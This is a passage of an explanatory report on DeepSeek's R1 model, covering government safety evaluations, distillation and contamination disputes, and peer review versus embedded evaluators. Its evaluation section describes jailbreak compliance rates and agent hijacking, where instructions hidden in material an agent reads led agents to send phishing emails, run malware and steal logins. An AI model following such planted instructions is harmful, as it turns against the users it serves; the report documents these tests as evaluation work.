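The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the most extensive government evaluation on 30 September 2025, 13 days after the Nature paper. CAISI compared R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528 and the later DeepSeek-V3.1 with four American models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American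 models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 presumably did no better.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI's 94% is therefore best compared with the 85.9% for R1 alone, not the 4.3% for the service. The two results are close, given that the prompts and model versions differed.

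The agreement matters because CAISI was not a neutral party. In NIST's announcement, the US commerce secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and the evaluation was part of a government plan to compare American models with those of an "adversary". The comparison also somewhat favours the American side because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are available only through their makers' services, which may have filters. But the American group also included gpt-oss, which is open-weight, so filters probably don't explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

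CAISI also tested how R1 behaves as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, which DeepSeek's report does not cover. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A filter that checks the user's message for keywords would be poorly suited to catching these attacks, because the user's message is harmless.

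CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. DeepSeek's safety report has no comparable test, and a filter that requires compliance with local policies would be unlikely to correct the problem.

In 2026 CAISI looked further into the areas that DeepSeek had not covered. It tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, on jailbreaks and on its safeguards for cyberattacks and biology. CAISI found that the safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaking and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, which suggests that R1's extreme weakness is not inevitable in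 an open model. DeepSeek may have made less progress. *Security Stress Test*, an outside evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a public jailbreak for the company's earlier V3.2 model still worked without modification.

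## What peer review could settle about copying, and whether other developers followed

DeepSeek could run the safety tests that the referees asked for, and outsiders could later compare the results with their own. The allegation that R1 had learned from OpenAI's models was harder to check, because most of the evidence is in DeepSeek's private training data and OpenAI's private usage records.

Distillation is a common technique, and DeepSeek used it openly when it trained smaller models on R1's answers. It becomes contentious when a company distills a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service. Developers can also train a model on a competitor's outputs by accident, because they collect web pages where people have posted chatbot answers. Contamination of the training data with test questions is a separate problem, which inflates a model's test scores whoever wrote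 the text.

### The accusation and DeepSeek's answer

According to Scientific American, media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Doing so could have improved R1 while saving computing power. It would also have weakened DeepSeek's main scientific claim, that R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek said in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that it had trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had added no synthetic data, meaning text written by AI. But it had noticed that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek denied intentionally including synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown",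 the final phase of pre-training. It also told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

The denials about pre-training and reasoning examples do not cover some of R1's general fine-tuning samples, which came from the data that DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that an earlier DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the answers in those samples and human annotators checked them. That account rules out direct copying from OpenAI at this step, but it does not establish what V2.5 was trained on.

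The gap matters more for R1's conversation than for its mathematics. Samples in the supplement's "general" category make up 22% of the fine-tuning set but only about 6% of its tokens, because they are short. Even if OpenAI's models had influenced all of these samples, that would hardly explain R1's scores on competition problems.

In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek also says that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. The base model could still have been trained only on web pages and e-books if DeepSeek used the licensed data at other stages or for other models, but DeepSeek does not name a model in that statement. A supplier could also have used a competitor's chatbot to produce its data, possibly without DeepSeek's knowledge.

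### Reinforcement learning on a model older than o1

DeepSeek's best evidence that its method does not need copied reasoning is an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024. OpenAI launched o1 a month later, so the model's training data could not have included o1's reasoning. DeepSeek trained the model with about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates and compared the result with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

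| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 22.3% | 18.1% |

GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME 2024. The 2025 results are more persuasive because that competition took place after Alibaba had released the base model. DeepSeek's version still scored about four times as high as Alibaba's.

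Qwen2-Math's release date rules out less than DeepSeek suggests. The company says it chose the model to make sure the base had not been trained on "reasoning trajectory data", but people had been posting step-by-step solutions by GPT-4 and other chatbots long before o1 was released, and Qwen2-Math may well have been trained on some of them.

The result also seems at odds with another passage in the supplement, where DeepSeek says its early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter and a 16-billion-parameter model "consistently failed" to improve meaningfully on AIME. The most likely explanation is that Qwen2-Math was already specialised in mathematics, which would fit the method's dependence on a strong base model. So the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce large gains without copied o1 reasoning, at least from a suitable starting point. It cannot show what was in R1's data,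 because a company with a method that works without copying could still copy to save time.

OpenAI also made o1 harder to copy by hiding its full reasoning from users and showing them only a summary. DeepSeek could still have collected o1's final answers, or asked a model to reconstruct the steps behind them, but it could not have copied long chains of thought like R1's directly from o1.

Two researchers who spoke to Scientific American found DeepSeek's denial credible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is a modest standard, since publications rarely include a model's full training data. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he could not be 100% sure that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek's recipe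 was probably good enough without them. Tunstall's argument is stronger because it rests on work outside DeepSeek, though it doesn't establish what data DeepSeek used.

### Had R1 seen the test questions?

Contamination was easier to investigate, because new examinations appear every year. DeepSeek admits that its filter, which looks for matching ten-token sequences, misses paraphrases. A test problem translated into Chinese, or retold with different names and numbers, might share no such sequence with the original and would then stay in the training data. The filter also doesn't prevent distillation, because it removes answers written by ChatGPT only if they happen to match a test.

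DeepSeek therefore tested R1 on newer competitions:

| | AMC 12 2024 (out of 150) | AIME 2025 (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 143.7 | 11.3 |
| o1 | 141.0 | 12.0 |
| V3 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 2.0 |
| Human participants, average | 61.7 | 6.2 |

R1's combined result would have qualified a student for the United States of America Mathematical Olympiad. The AIME result is particularly good evidence because DeepSeek used the second of the two 2025 papers, which students sat in February, after R1's weights were released in January. DeepSeek therefore could not have trained that model on those questions, and anyone can repeat the test on the same weights.

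R1 solved 75% of the AIME 2025 problems, down from 79.8% on AIME 2024. The difference is less than one question on a 15-question exam, so contamination cannot account for much of the earlier score unless the 2025 exam was much easier. New problems can still resemble old ones, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its training data may have included discussions of related problems, which human contestants also study.

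DeepSeek also tested R1 on 366 problems from 93 competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them, and GPT-4o solved 24.7%. This is a weaker check on contamination because some of the competitions may have taken place before the base model's July 2024 knowledge cutoff, but it covers many more problems. These results support R1's mathematical ability but provide little evidence about older benchmarks in other subjects, for which DeepSeek offers no equally clean retest.

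### The allegations of 2026

American companies and agencies made new accusations in 2026, most of which are not about R1. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of those exchanges, or about 1%, to DeepSeek.

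Anthropic accused DeepSeek of prompting Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce training data for a reasoning model. It said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, as a reward model for reinforcement learning, and rewrite politically sensitive queries in a form that censors would accept. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek through data attached to the requests.

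The number of exchanges is small next to MiniMax's 13 million, but if DeepSeek had turned each one into a training sample, they would equal almost a fifth of R1's fine-tuning set. Anthropic named no DeepSeek model and gave no dates for the campaign, so its account neither confirms nor refutes what DeepSeek told the referees about OpenAI. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek and used the case to argue for export controls on chips, which is a reason for someone else to examine the underlying records.

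The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, cover activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, long after R1's release. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports one of Anthropic's accusations, that Chinese laboratories sent their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the responses as their own. That would deceive customers whether or not the laboratories trained on the responses. In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train newer models. The reports relied largely on anonymous sources and statements from American AI providers, and no public technical evidence backed them.

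Only one of these accusations names R1, and it comes from the US government rather than a developer. The NSA, CISA and FBI state in a joint advisory on distillation (2026) that DeepSeek has run organised campaigns since at least 2024, aimed partly at reasoning capabilities, "to train its R1 and V3 models". The timing is plausible, since DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later.

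This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's account in Nature, though the two may not directly contradict each other. The agencies list Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets of six Chinese companies collectively. DeepSeek's statement about OpenAI would be false if it took R1's reasoning examples from GPT models, and literally true but badly misleading if it took them from Claude. American companies' records could show that DeepSeek collected their models' outputs, but showing that those outputs went into R1 would require DeepSeek's own training data.

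The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times published a response to Anthropic's accusations, though not from DeepSeek. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said the claims reflected "technological hegemony anxiety" and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate. Its complaint, which Tian's point does not address, is about fraudulent accounts and use of Claude against its terms.

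### Was R1 the first?

Major large language models had undergone peer review before R1. OpenAI presented GPT-3 at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference, in 2020, and Google published PaLM in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2023. Scientific American's description of R1 as thought to be the first is therefore wrong if taken literally.

Nature had already published a paper on a large language model from a leading company. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Med-PaLM, Google's adaptation of PaLM for medical questions. The researchers trained a short set of prompt values on examples from clinicians and left PaLM's own parameters unchanged. The referees were therefore assessing a specialised medical system, and the paper did not describe how Google had built PaLM. Google also kept the weights private, so outsiders could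 not rerun the tests as they can with R1.

Nature's editorial on R1, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), makes the narrower claim that none of the most widely used models had previously been independently reviewed in a research journal. This is easier to defend because R1 was a general-purpose model that millions of people had already downloaded, and the paper dealt with how DeepSeek had trained it.

### Nature's case for review and a critic's reply

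The editorial argues that companies should not be the only ones to evaluate their models, since they can choose benchmarks on which those models do well. R1's review supports this argument because it led DeepSeek to add the safety report and clarify what kinds of data it had used. Sun thought the review helped verify that the model was valid and useful, and urged other firms to submit their models to peer review. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", allowing others to verify and improve its algorithms. Kambhampati still thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the company's models.

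A critique in the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence argues that the disclosures should have gone further. Its author, a researcher in AI governance, explains the objections in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The first is that the supplement counts the mathematics and programming problems but does not adequately explain where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected them, or whether they raise problems of bias or copyright.

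The objection is a little too sweeping. DeepSeek does name some sources, including 5,151 problems from the programming sites Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. It took its bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, where programmers share code. But these disclosures cover only a small part of the training data, and a reader could not reconstruct the full set from them. The author wants developers to publish "datasheets", standard documents recording where a dataset came from and how its makers processed it. Datasheets would make it harder for developers to give vague answers, but would not settle the distillation dispute on their own, because a company that concealed copying from referees could also leave it out of a datasheet.

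The critic calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that all the tests are static, whereas real attackers change their methods. "Static" is a fair description of a jailbreak test with fixed templates. The critic's main objection is that the paper never discusses who is responsible when R1 produces something harmful. Referees could reasonably have asked DeepSeek what it would do about a reported harm, but they could not have decided who is legally liable. The critic also calls the research's technical contributions "tremendous".

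### What developers did next

No leading developer seems to have had its main general-purpose model peer-reviewed by a journal since then. Google DeepMind published AlphaProof, a system that writes machine-checkable mathematical proofs, in Nature in November 2025. But like Med-PaLM, AlphaProof is a specialised system, and Google could describe it without opening its flagship Gemini models to referees.

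Timing is one obstacle. Nearly eight months passed between R1's preprint and the Nature paper, and DeepSeek updated R1 and released V3.1 in that time. A company that waited for a journal's review before launching a model would fall behind its competitors, but if it launched first, the public would already be exposed to the risks by the time the review was finished.

DeepSeek itself did not keep up the practice. Its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 covers the model's design, training and benchmark scores but has no counterpart to R1's safety report. The evidence described earlier about jailbreaks of V4 came from outside evaluators. The R1 paper therefore looks more like a one-time concession to referees than a change in how the company documents its models.

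In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took a different approach by giving outside evaluators access to the companies themselves. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Nature's review of R1 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Eight referees chosen by the journal | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
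| Access | The manuscript, DeepSeek's replies and the public weights | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Publication | Nature published the reports and replies | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's scheme includes more organisations, but what each can find out depends on the scope it has agreed with the company.

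This kind of access could help answer the questions Nature's referees had to leave open. An evaluator working inside DeepSeek might search the fine-tuning data for OpenAI's outputs, or compare the reported GPU-hours with the cluster's logs, if the agreement covered those records. Evaluators can also work while a model is still in development. But Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on the terms with evaluators they had accepted, whereas DeepSeek had to satisfy an editor who could refuse to publish its paper.
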